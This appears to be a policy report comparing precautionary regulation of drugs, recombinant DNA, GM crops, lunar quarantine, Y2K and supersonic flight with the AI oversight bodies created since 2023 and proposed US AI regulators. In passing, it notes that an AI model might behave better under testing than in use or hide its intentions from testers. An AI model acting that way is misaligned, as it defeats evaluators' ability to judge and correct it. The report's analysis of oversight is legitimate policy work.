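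The exact percentages depend on the assumption that half of candidate drugs work, in which case a threshold of 27.9% would mean that about 22% of approved drugs for pancreatic cancer were useless. If only one candidate in ten worked, about 72% would be useless, although the best threshold would then be stricter. The calculation also leaves out the price of drugs and the possibility that companies would submit weaker candidates if approval became easier. But it is still a good reason not to use one standard for every disease, because a patient with no other treatment loses much more when the FDA rejects a good drug.

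### The FDA in 2026

The improvement in speed may be fragile. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency is still recovering from layoffs and early retirements in 2025, and that drug developers are finding it harder to deal with. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reported that his temporary successor would leave on 4 December. Some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

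Makary had created a voucher programme that promised to review selected drugs in one or two months. In June, RAPS's *DIA* reported that a former head of the FDA's new drugs office had called this timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". The agency awarded 22 vouchers, but none after Makary left. In November, McGovern (2026) covered reports that the agency had dropped the programme (*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*), though the health department said the pilot was continuing. The user fee law expires in September 2027, so Congress will have to decide whether to renew the system that shortened reviews in the 1990s.

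### Would the same system work for AI?

Carpenter and Ezell examine the conditions that approval regulation, with its compulsory testing and veto, needs to work. They find that frontier AI meets few of them well. They take no position on whether such regulation does more good than harm for medicines.

| What the regulator needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model that users can modify after release |
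| Known companies | Firms register the drugs they test | The leading developers are known, but smaller ones may be hard to find |
| Tests for known harms | Decades of data on problems such as liver damage | No established signs of catastrophic risk |
| A view of tests and development | Hospitals, scientists and officials can see trials | Developers keep much of their testing private |
| Outside support | Doctors and insurers help to enforce the rules | Few comparable institutions |

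The product is hard to define because a developer or customer can change a model's abilities by training it further or connecting it to other software. Officials would have to decide which changes need a new approval. The industry is also hard to define, and the AI Now Institute points out that Walmart is an AI company if the industry includes every company that builds AI for its own use.

Approval before sale may also come too late for AI models. A failed drug can sit safely on a shelf, but someone could steal a dangerous model before its release. A regulator might therefore have to approve a model's training as well as its sale, which would give officials much more control over research.

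Carpenter and Ezell consider testing perhaps the biggest obstacle. If a drug seriously harms none of 3,000 trial patients, statisticians can be 95% confident that it would seriously harm fewer than about one in 1,000 similar patients. No comparable sample exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. Testers can search for dangerous behaviour, but mostly in situations they have imagined. Financial regulators had the same problem before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model might also behave better during a test than in use.

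Enforcement is the other main obstacle. Developers could move to countries with weaker rules, and a dangerous model might affect people everywhere. But training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, which officials might be able to detect, and its cost may limit the number of companies they have to watch. Requiring approval would become less practical if training became cheap enough for many small developers to build such models.

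Carpenter and Ezell think regulators can still borrow from how drug approval developed. The 1906 law worked without a veto over new drugs, and the FDA's later standards relied on advances in statistics and clinical trials. An AI regulator could similarly begin with registration, reporting and a system for collecting incidents, and use what it learns to develop better tests. European drug regulators were once less strict than the FDA but moved towards the American approach, so international competition need not weaken standards.

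This gradual approach supports gathering information first and adding a veto only when tests are good enough to justify one. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that society might not recover from the worst AI disasters. Congress could respond to the sulfanilamide deaths with a better law because that disaster, though terrible, was small.

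## When has precaution been relaxed or ended?

Fears about genetic engineering came closer to being a pure false alarm than fears about drugs or nuclear power. In the early 1970s, scientists worried that altered bacteria might escape from laboratories and start an epidemic. Three decades later, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the research had not accidentally produced any new epidemic disease. The United States began relaxing its rules in 1979. Europe adopted stricter rules in 1990, added to them for years, and agreed to relax some only in 2026.

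### How did American biologists end their own moratorium?

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to combine bacterial genes with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist telephoned him to object that the combined DNA might end up in a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg put off that part of the work. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop the riskiest experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) until a conference could discuss them.

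About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that lawyers spent an evening warning them about lawsuits and government control, which made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people opposed the final statement. A day later, a new committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

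According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, one principle agreed at Asilomar was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Scientists could therefore argue for weaker containment whenever the estimate fell, without overturning the system.

The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory to one with airlocks and protective suits. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH director, insisted on guidelines instead of legally binding regulations, partly because the agency could revise guidelines more easily. Scientists who ignored them risked losing their NIH funding. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but were too divided to pass any.

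Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, also led a direct test of the danger. Their team put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. In January 1979, after years of experiments with the gut bacterium *E. coli* had caused no known harm, the NIH eased the containment rules for such experiments and made universities responsible for most enforcement. It later exempted some kinds of experiment, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*.

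The pause lasted about seven months, but the strict rules that followed lasted almost four years. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted bacteria to produce human insulin had to work at Porton Down, a British military research centre, because it could not find a secure enough laboratory at home. A rival group working with the new company Genentech used synthetic DNA, which needed less containment, and succeeded first. Insulin made by bacteria reached American patients in 1982, so the rules did not delay this product for long. Nobody seems to have estimated how much the rules held back biology as a whole.

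The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the NIH should not regulate research it also paid for. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest. Such a conflict is a reason to look carefully at any decision to relax the rules, but the NIH's decision held up well. By the time it made that decision, the agency had also added members of the public to its committee. Fredrickson had feared that they would not understand the science, but he came to think they had reduced the political tension.

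### What happened to the committee and its rules?

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee was running out of work by 1982. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes how *Splicing Life*, a report on the ethics of human genetic engineering, then suggested that the committee review experiments that put DNA into people. The committee agreed, and reviewed its first gene therapy trial in 1989. This expanded its mandate, but with some reason, since a patient died in a gene therapy trial ten years later.

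*How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) describes how the committee's role then shrank in stages. From 2016 the committee reviewed only trials with unusual risks, about 1% of the total. In 2019 the NIH stopped using it to review trials and replaced it with a committee that discussed new biotechnologies in general. The new committee held its last meeting in September 2025, after the Trump administration decided to close it. These changes removed an extra public review, but the FDA still has to authorise every gene therapy trial.

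The guidelines have outlasted both committees. A university that receives federal funding for recombinant DNA research must follow them for all such work, even privately funded projects, as *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains. In August 2026 the NIH proposed to replace them with a broader policy. According to an NIH comparison (2026), the new policy would also cover natural germs that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions. It would no longer cover modified plants, and it would let a single member of a university's safety committee approve some low-risk work. The public could comment until 19 October.

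After fifty years, a system built for one uncertain danger may become a general system for laboratory safety. Critics of regulation could fairly call this a ratchet, but the new duties would address a better-established danger than the original ones did, because natural germs have infected many laboratory workers.

### Why did Europe take longer?

Europe did not start out more cautious than the United States. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that in 1976 advisers to a European biologists' organisation compared the American and British guidelines and left each country to choose between them.

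American and European rules later diverged. In 1986 the American government decided to regulate biotechnology mainly through existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests. In 1990 the European Community adopted two directives, one for work in laboratories and factories and one for releasing modified organisms into the environment. Under the release directive, a company needed approval to release any genetically engineered organism, however small or familiar the change.

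European governments approved more than a dozen modified organisms under this system, but the approvals stopped in October 1998. The following June, five governments declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel found in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. By then the EU had adopted the stricter rules, and it had resumed approvals in 2004.

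Ending the deadlock changed little on farms. European farmers grow only one genetically modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is unsafe, and more than half have done so. Yet the EU imports millions of tons of modified soya a year for animal feed. In the United States, more than 90% of the maize, soya and cotton planted is genetically modified.

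Reassuring evidence did not settle the dispute over genetically modified organisms. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of research it had funded, involving more than 500 independent groups, and concluded that these organisms were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants.

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law on genetically modified organisms also covered newer gene-editing methods. The law exempted plants that breeders had produced by using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, because those plants had a long safety record. A plant with one deliberate change therefore faced much stricter rules than a plant with many random ones.

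The European Commission proposed new rules for gene-edited plants in 2023, and the European Parliament and member states adopted them on 17 June 2026. Edited plants equivalent to conventional ones will need only a check that they qualify. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, a review by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, points out that the law still offers no simpler route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

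The new rules will not apply until 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling, and judges could still overturn them. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported in September that the Slovak government and a group led by German organic breeders had brought separate cases. England relaxed its gene-editing rules after Brexit, but a legal challenge there could force changes too. *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) reported that a hearing on the remedy was due in November.

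Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim estimated in 2022 that growing modified crops in the EU as widely as other countries do could save the equivalent of 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to 7.5% of the EU's farming emissions. Most of the saving depends on higher European yields preventing farmers elsewhere from clearing land, which is hard to verify. Two of the three researchers worked for the Breakthrough Institute, which favours such technologies.

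### What explains the difference?

Precaution lasted longer in Europe than in the United States partly because European rules were harder to change. The NIH could revise its guidelines by itself, while changing EU law requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the Parliament and most member states. But European governments approved crops under the 1990 directive until 1998, so the difficulty of changing the law cannot explain why the approvals stopped. It explains much better why the rules were still in force in 2018, when the court had to apply a 2001 law to methods that its drafters had not considered.

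Another explanation is that scientists kept control in the United States and lost it in Europe. At Asilomar they discussed laboratory accidents and mostly left out social and ethical questions, which made the problem easier to resolve through experiments. But expert control cannot be essential to relaxing rules, because the NIH kept easing its guidelines after adding lay members to its committee.

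Many accounts of European opposition to genetic modification emphasise food scandals. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after ministers had spent years saying that beef was safe. The first large shipments of genetically modified American soya arrived that autumn, and British supermarkets soon began removing modified ingredients from their own products. The timing fits the collapse of approvals in 1998, but the directives of 1990 came before these events. German opposition was also older. The chemical company Hoechst applied in 1984 to make insulin with modified bacteria in Frankfurt, and could not begin production until 1998.

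Consumer distrust may have mattered more than the law. In *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, GMWatch attributes the near-absence of modified crops in Europe to opposition from consumers and the market. GMWatch campaigns against the crops, but its explanation is plausible because farmers gain little from a crop that shops refuse to sell. If GMWatch is right, much of the forgone benefit would have been lost even without regulation. Europeans accepted insulin from modified bacteria much more readily, probably because patients could see how it helped them.

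What Europe allowed was consistent with trade interests. American companies sold most of the modified seeds, so European farmers had reason to welcome an obstacle to American maize, while livestock farmers wanted cheap imported feed and continued to get it. But some large European companies were developing modified crops too, and they lost money because of the deadlock. Businesses are still divided over the 2026 law. Thirty agri-food organisations welcomed it, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026), while organic breeders and some food traders are trying to stop it.

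Distrust after the BSE scandal best explains when Europe stopped approving genetically modified crops, and the difficulty of changing EU law helps explain why it took so long to relax its rules. The United States was sometimes slow too. The FDA took about twenty years, until 2015, to approve a fast-growing genetically modified salmon.

### The lunar quarantine

Before the first Moon landing, some scientists worried that astronauts might bring back microbes that could infect people or crops. An interagency committee that included NASA and the government's health and agriculture departments oversaw the precautions. In 1966, NASA asked Congress for about $9 million to build a special laboratory in Houston.

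The crew of Apollo 11 spent 21 days in isolation after leaving the Moon in July 1969, while scientists exposed mice, plants and other organisms to lunar dust. NASA also isolated the crews of Apollo 12 and Apollo 14. After these tests found no sign of life, NASA ended the quarantine in 1971, before Apollo 15. The regulation allowing NASA to quarantine people remained in force until 1991, but it cost almost nothing because nobody used it.

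The quarantine might not have worked if lunar microbes had existed. The Apollo 11 crew opened their capsule in the Pacific Ocean, and lunar material later escaped from sealed cabinets in the laboratory. The historian Dagomar Degroot argued in 2023 that NASA officials knew the system could not reliably contain a lunar microbe. If he is right, the United States paid for a precaution that would have given little protection.

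### The year 2000 centre

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared the programs would fail when 1999 became 2000. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in Washington in early 1999 with United Nations support and World Bank funding. It helped national coordinators share information and had no regulatory power. It closed in March 2000, as planned.

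The repairs cost far more than the centre did. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on them. Few serious failures followed, and critics pointed out that countries such as Italy, which had started late and spent less, also had few problems. But these countries benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, and some of the faults were real. An American spy satellite system stopped working properly for several days, and a British hospital laboratory gave pregnant women incorrect Down's syndrome screening results.

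The centre's closure is weak evidence that governments can easily close a regulator. The danger it dealt with was tied to a specific date, after which keeping the centre open would have made little sense, and no company had built its business around the centre.

### The supersonic ban

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1964 the government tested public reactions by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, causing about eight booms a day for six months. By the end, roughly a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an existing body, banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The ban was only partly precautionary, because the nuisance was real and the uncertainty was about how much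 of it people could tolerate.

The FAA recognised in 1973 that aircraft might eventually fly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. But the rule limited speed instead of noise, so it would have applied even to a silent aircraft. In February 2025, Boom Supersonic, whose founder Blake Scholl criticised the proposed AI agency, flew faster than sound under a special permit, without an audible boom.

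That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days. The FAA published its proposal in July 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The proposal would let aircraft fly at any speed if the pressure from a boom was no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground. DLA Piper (2026) noted that the rule was still pending in late August. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to require the change, but the Senate had not voted on its own version.

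The FAA estimates in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) that allowing these flights would save $2.4 million in paperwork for special permits. The estimate leaves out what faster travel would have been worth, which is hard to estimate for two reasons. The Concorde, which flew passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound, was very expensive to run even where it was legal, and for most of the ban's history nobody had shown that an airliner could fly supersonically over land without a boom.

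### Do moratoriums end or become bans?

Matthew Barnett, who opposes a long pause in AI development, divides moratoriums into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. He lists two among those soon lifted: the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA and a 2014 pause on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The lasting bans he lists include those on human cloning, on editing genes that children would inherit, and on nuclear tests above ground.

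The lunar quarantine would fit his first group and the supersonic ban his second. The year 2000 centre fits neither, since it stopped nobody from doing anything. The other cases show that the groups are less distinct than they look:

- Biologists ended their pause in 1975, but fifty years of NIH rules followed.
- Europe's approval deadlock ended in 2004, but its farmers still grow almost no modified crops.
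- The American government lifted its pause on gain-of-function research in 2017. It imposed a new one in 2025 and has since prohibited the most dangerous kinds, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.
- The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The treaty that banned tests above ground came two years later.

A lasting ban is not always a mistake. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the Asilomar meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), and few people want to repeal it.

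Barnett thinks governments would probably extend a temporary AI pause because nobody could prove a new system safe, and he put the chance of long-lasting restrictions on advanced AI at between 10% and 50%. Biologists never proved that recombinant DNA was safe in every case, but the NIH relaxed its rules because repeated experiments had caused no harm, which is a much easier standard to meet. However, Barnett points out that an AI system might hide its intentions from its testers. Bacteria cannot do that, so a good test record is weaker evidence of safety for AI.

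### What did the quickly relaxed precautions have in common?

| Case | Legal form | When evidence arrived | Who gained from keeping it | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US recombinant DNA | Guidelines, with an advisory body | Within about three years | Few organised groups | The NIH |
| EU modified organisms | Laws requiring approval | Over decades | Organic breeders and sellers of unmodified food | The Commission, Parliament and most member states together |
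| Lunar quarantine | An interagency body and a NASA rule | Within two years | Almost nobody | NASA, with the committee's advice |
| Year 2000 centre | A temporary body without powers | On a known date | Almost nobody | Its sponsors, by letting it close on schedule |
| Supersonic flight | An FAA rule | Slowly, through special test flights | People who would have heard the booms | The FAA or Congress |

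Getting evidence quickly helped, but it was not enough by itself. Europe kept its rules for years after the Commission had concluded that genetically modified organisms were not inherently riskier. Having a rule that was legally easy to change was not enough either. The FAA could have changed its own rule at any time, but that power alone did not lead it to do so.

The NIH and NASA also had a strong reason to relax their precautions, because much of the burden fell on them. The NIH's guidelines slowed research it was paying for, and NASA wanted its astronauts and Moon rocks out of isolation. In Europe, the burden fell mostly on seed companies and on farmers who might have wanted their products. The supersonic ban cost American companies little at first, because Congress had stopped funding the country's own supersonic airliner in 1971. American nuclear regulators lost a similar reason to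 relax their rules when Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission.

Five cases cannot establish such a pattern, especially since they are well-known examples rather than a random sample. People remember precautions that ended dramatically or lasted unusually long more readily than ordinary ones. The estimates of how often agencies close come from lists of hundreds of agencies, but nobody seems to have compiled a similar list of precautionary rules, so the share that governments eventually relax is unknown.

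## What has happened to the AI bodies created since 2023?

Between November 2023 and early 2024, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each created a public body for advanced AI, and all three still exist. The British body has taken on more work but has no legal powers. The American one has lost leaders and influence. The European one has gained powers, although legislators have postponed many related rules. The American case suggests that a government's control over AI can grow quickly while its specialist agency stays small.

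### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government announced the AI Safety Institute at an international summit in November 2023. The institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up that spring with £100 million. In the founding paper, the government said the institute was not a regulator and that its mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

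The institute has no statute of its own and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could close it or change its work without asking Parliament. It tests developers' models by agreement, often before release, but cannot block a release.

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud. Ministers mainly redirected the institute's work, dropping some subjects and adding others, and gave it no new powers.

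The institute has expanded its research funding. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems behave as intended. The fund began with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The donation gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models it tests. Nobody has shown that it softened a test result, and the donation falls far short of proving capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

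Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but by the spring of 2026 it had not introduced a bill to create them. In its first two and a half years, the institute did not become the licensing body that critics of early preparation might have feared.

### The US centre and its three names

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but the department kept the institute.

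In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new remit was to concentrate on demonstrable national security risks, assess foreign AI systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Testing continued under the new name. NIST announced in May 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to evaluations before release. According to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, officials had renegotiated the centre's earlier agreements to fit the administration's policies, and the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations.

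*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that by November the centre had no permanent head. Officials had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

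The centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This name followed an order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

Some critics fear that the White House will alter or tone down the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more support, which suggests that companies don't always want a weak tester, although a company may also prefer one federal tester to many state ones.

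Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. IFP, a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. One House bill would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that money alone would probably not give the centre enough authority for its long list of tasks.

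These sums are small even over a long period. With a discount rate of 3% and Lewis's closure rate of about 1.5% for regulators, the earlier formula gives an expected total cost of about $220 million for a body that costs $10 million every year. Winter and Bullock's claim that building expertise is cheap therefore holds for the centre's own budget, but the main costs to American developers in 2026 came from other parts of the government.

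### American control grew outside the centre

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the leading role in judging AI models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process with several steps:

- Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks.
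- The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

NIST, the centre's parent, has only a consulting role. The order also states that the section does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary system may miss developers who decline to join, and that the order relies on money agencies already have.

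The administration went beyond voluntary review that same month by restricting Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Officials finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the British institute because it depends on developers sharing their models.

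Then the White House turned to self-regulation. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary four-point pact that emphasises independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this to mean the country would stick with self-regulation. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were complying. Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

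Congress created no agency during these months, and the centre's annual funding stayed the same, so measuring mandate growth by agency budgets would have missed the move towards licensing. That move was not necessarily an overreaction, because officials were responding to models with advanced hacking abilities, which may be a real danger. But companies bore the costs of having to get approval without the published standards and deadlines that a statute could provide.

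### The EU AI Office and the AI Act

The European Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, a few months before the EU adopted the AI Act. The office is a department of the Commission, which funds it and appoints its head. It had more than 125 staff by 2025. It enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models and also promotes the development and use of AI in Europe. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly both regulated and promoted nuclear power until Congress split the agency.

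The Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. For most language models, developers can estimate the number with a simple formula:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is just under the threshold, while training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

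A threshold like this can miss efficient models. Training the base model behind DeepSeek's inexpensive 2025 release took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold, because only some of its parameters are active for each token. The Commission can designate such a model individually, so covering it does not require a new law.

The threshold can also widen the office's mandate without any decision by officials. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the cost of training a model at the threshold halves about every two years, and more developers can afford to cross it. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025. The Commission can raise the threshold unless the Parliament or the member states object, which is much easier than amending the Act.

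Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers do not need a licence to release a model, so the AI Office is closer to a rule-writing body than to the FDA.

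Another part of the Act covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. In 2026 the EU postponed most of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. The main duties for general-purpose models remained in force.

The same amendments also enlarged the system by prohibiting AI tools that create sexual images of real people without consent, and by giving the AI Office direct supervision of some products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

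In July 2025, leaders of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and they eventually got 12 to 16 months. This might be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, but it might also have been a practical response to late technical standards. Companies needed those standards in order to comply, so enforcing the original dates would have been difficult.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the EU agreed within months, whereas its relaxation of the rules on gene-edited plants took almost three years. The high-risk rules had not yet taken effect, so few people had built a business around them, and a fixed deadline forced legislators to decide.

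### Growth, redirection or retreat?

| Body | Growth | Redirection | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More research funding and work on crime | From safety in general to security | Bias and freedom of speech left out |
| US centre | Agreements with more developers | Towards national security and against foreign regulation | No permanent head, no published research, less independence |
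| EU AI Office | Power to fine developers, and wider supervision | Little so far | High-risk rules postponed |

The survival of all three bodies is weak evidence that they will last, because their combined age is only about nine years. If governments closed such bodies at Lewis's overall rate of 3.9% a year, the chance that all three would still exist today would be about 70% (e^(−0.039 × 9)). At the faster British rate of 7.4%, it would be about 51%.

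They also provide no evidence of what happens to a regulator after a false alarm, because AI has become more capable since they were created and nobody has shown that the danger is absent. The British and American bodies have no binding powers, so companies have had little reason to support or oppose them. The EU has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months.

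### Who would pay for a new American regulator, and who would control it?

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, and their fees provide most of its funding. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Most brokers must remain members to do business with the public. FINRA's predecessor began work in 1939, so an industry-funded regulator can last as long as a public one.

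Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Testing would be voluntary at first, then required for release in the United States once the process had proved effective. The plan would therefore become approval regulation if it worked as intended.

Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Yang Chen of Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, added that the new body would answer to the SEC and that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX had praised Hassabis's version. Support from rival companies may mean that the plan is sensible, or that they all expect to influence the body they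 would pay for.

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn about this conflict of interest in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. They compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA tries to limit the problem by giving its board more public members than industry members. But the public members can acquire interests of their own, and the board may then drift from the public's priorities.

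The problem could be worse in AI, because there are so few companies. If the six that signed the September pact split the cost equally, each would supply about 17% of the budget, so any one's threat to leave would be serious as long as membership was voluntary. Nguyen and colleagues want money from outside the industry to fund the writing of safety standards, and companies to pay for shared testing equipment. They also point out that developers now decide what outsiders may test in each release, so even an independent body could be ineffective without guaranteed access.

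In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) proposes a public agency with about five members. It would investigate, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders, and it might have to weigh costs against benefits when making rules. He leaves open whether companies should pay for it and whether it should license models. He would like its members to be independent, but he thinks the Supreme Court's recent ruling probably prevents Congress from protecting them from dismissal. A president could publicly promise not to remove them without cause, but nobody could enforce the promise.

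Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, followed their draft of the Great American AI Act with the FRONTIER Act. *What They're Saying*, a press release, describes the new act as an updated version of part of that draft. The FRONTIER Act keeps the draft's mandatory safety plans and audits, and developers would report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

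| Proposal | Who pays | Who could dismiss the leaders | Is approval required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | Possibly AI companies | Probably the president | Left open |
| Hassabis's standards body | AI companies | Depends on its charter | Not at first, but later for release in the US |
| Administration's plan | AI companies | Unsettled, under SEC oversight | Unsettled |
| FRONTIER Act | Taxpayers, for the new office | The president | No, but audits and reports are compulsory |

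Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the government to do more of the testing itself. In the committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she called for the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security to lead the testing of frontier models. Taxpayers would presumably pay for those experts, and the president could replace most of the officials in charge. This would reduce the industry's financial influence but leave the testers exposed to the kind of political pressure that critics see at the Commerce Department's centre. Testing would also cost developers much more if a failed test kept a model off the market, as Khanna's licensing plan would allow.

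*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, another proposal from 2026, would sort models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and place independent examiners inside companies. Safeguards would become stricter as a model's hazard level rose, which could limit the cost for harmless models if the levels were accurate. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the science is ready for such measurements. Tests become too easy as models improve, and a certificate may be out of date after the next change to a system.

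### What has become law?

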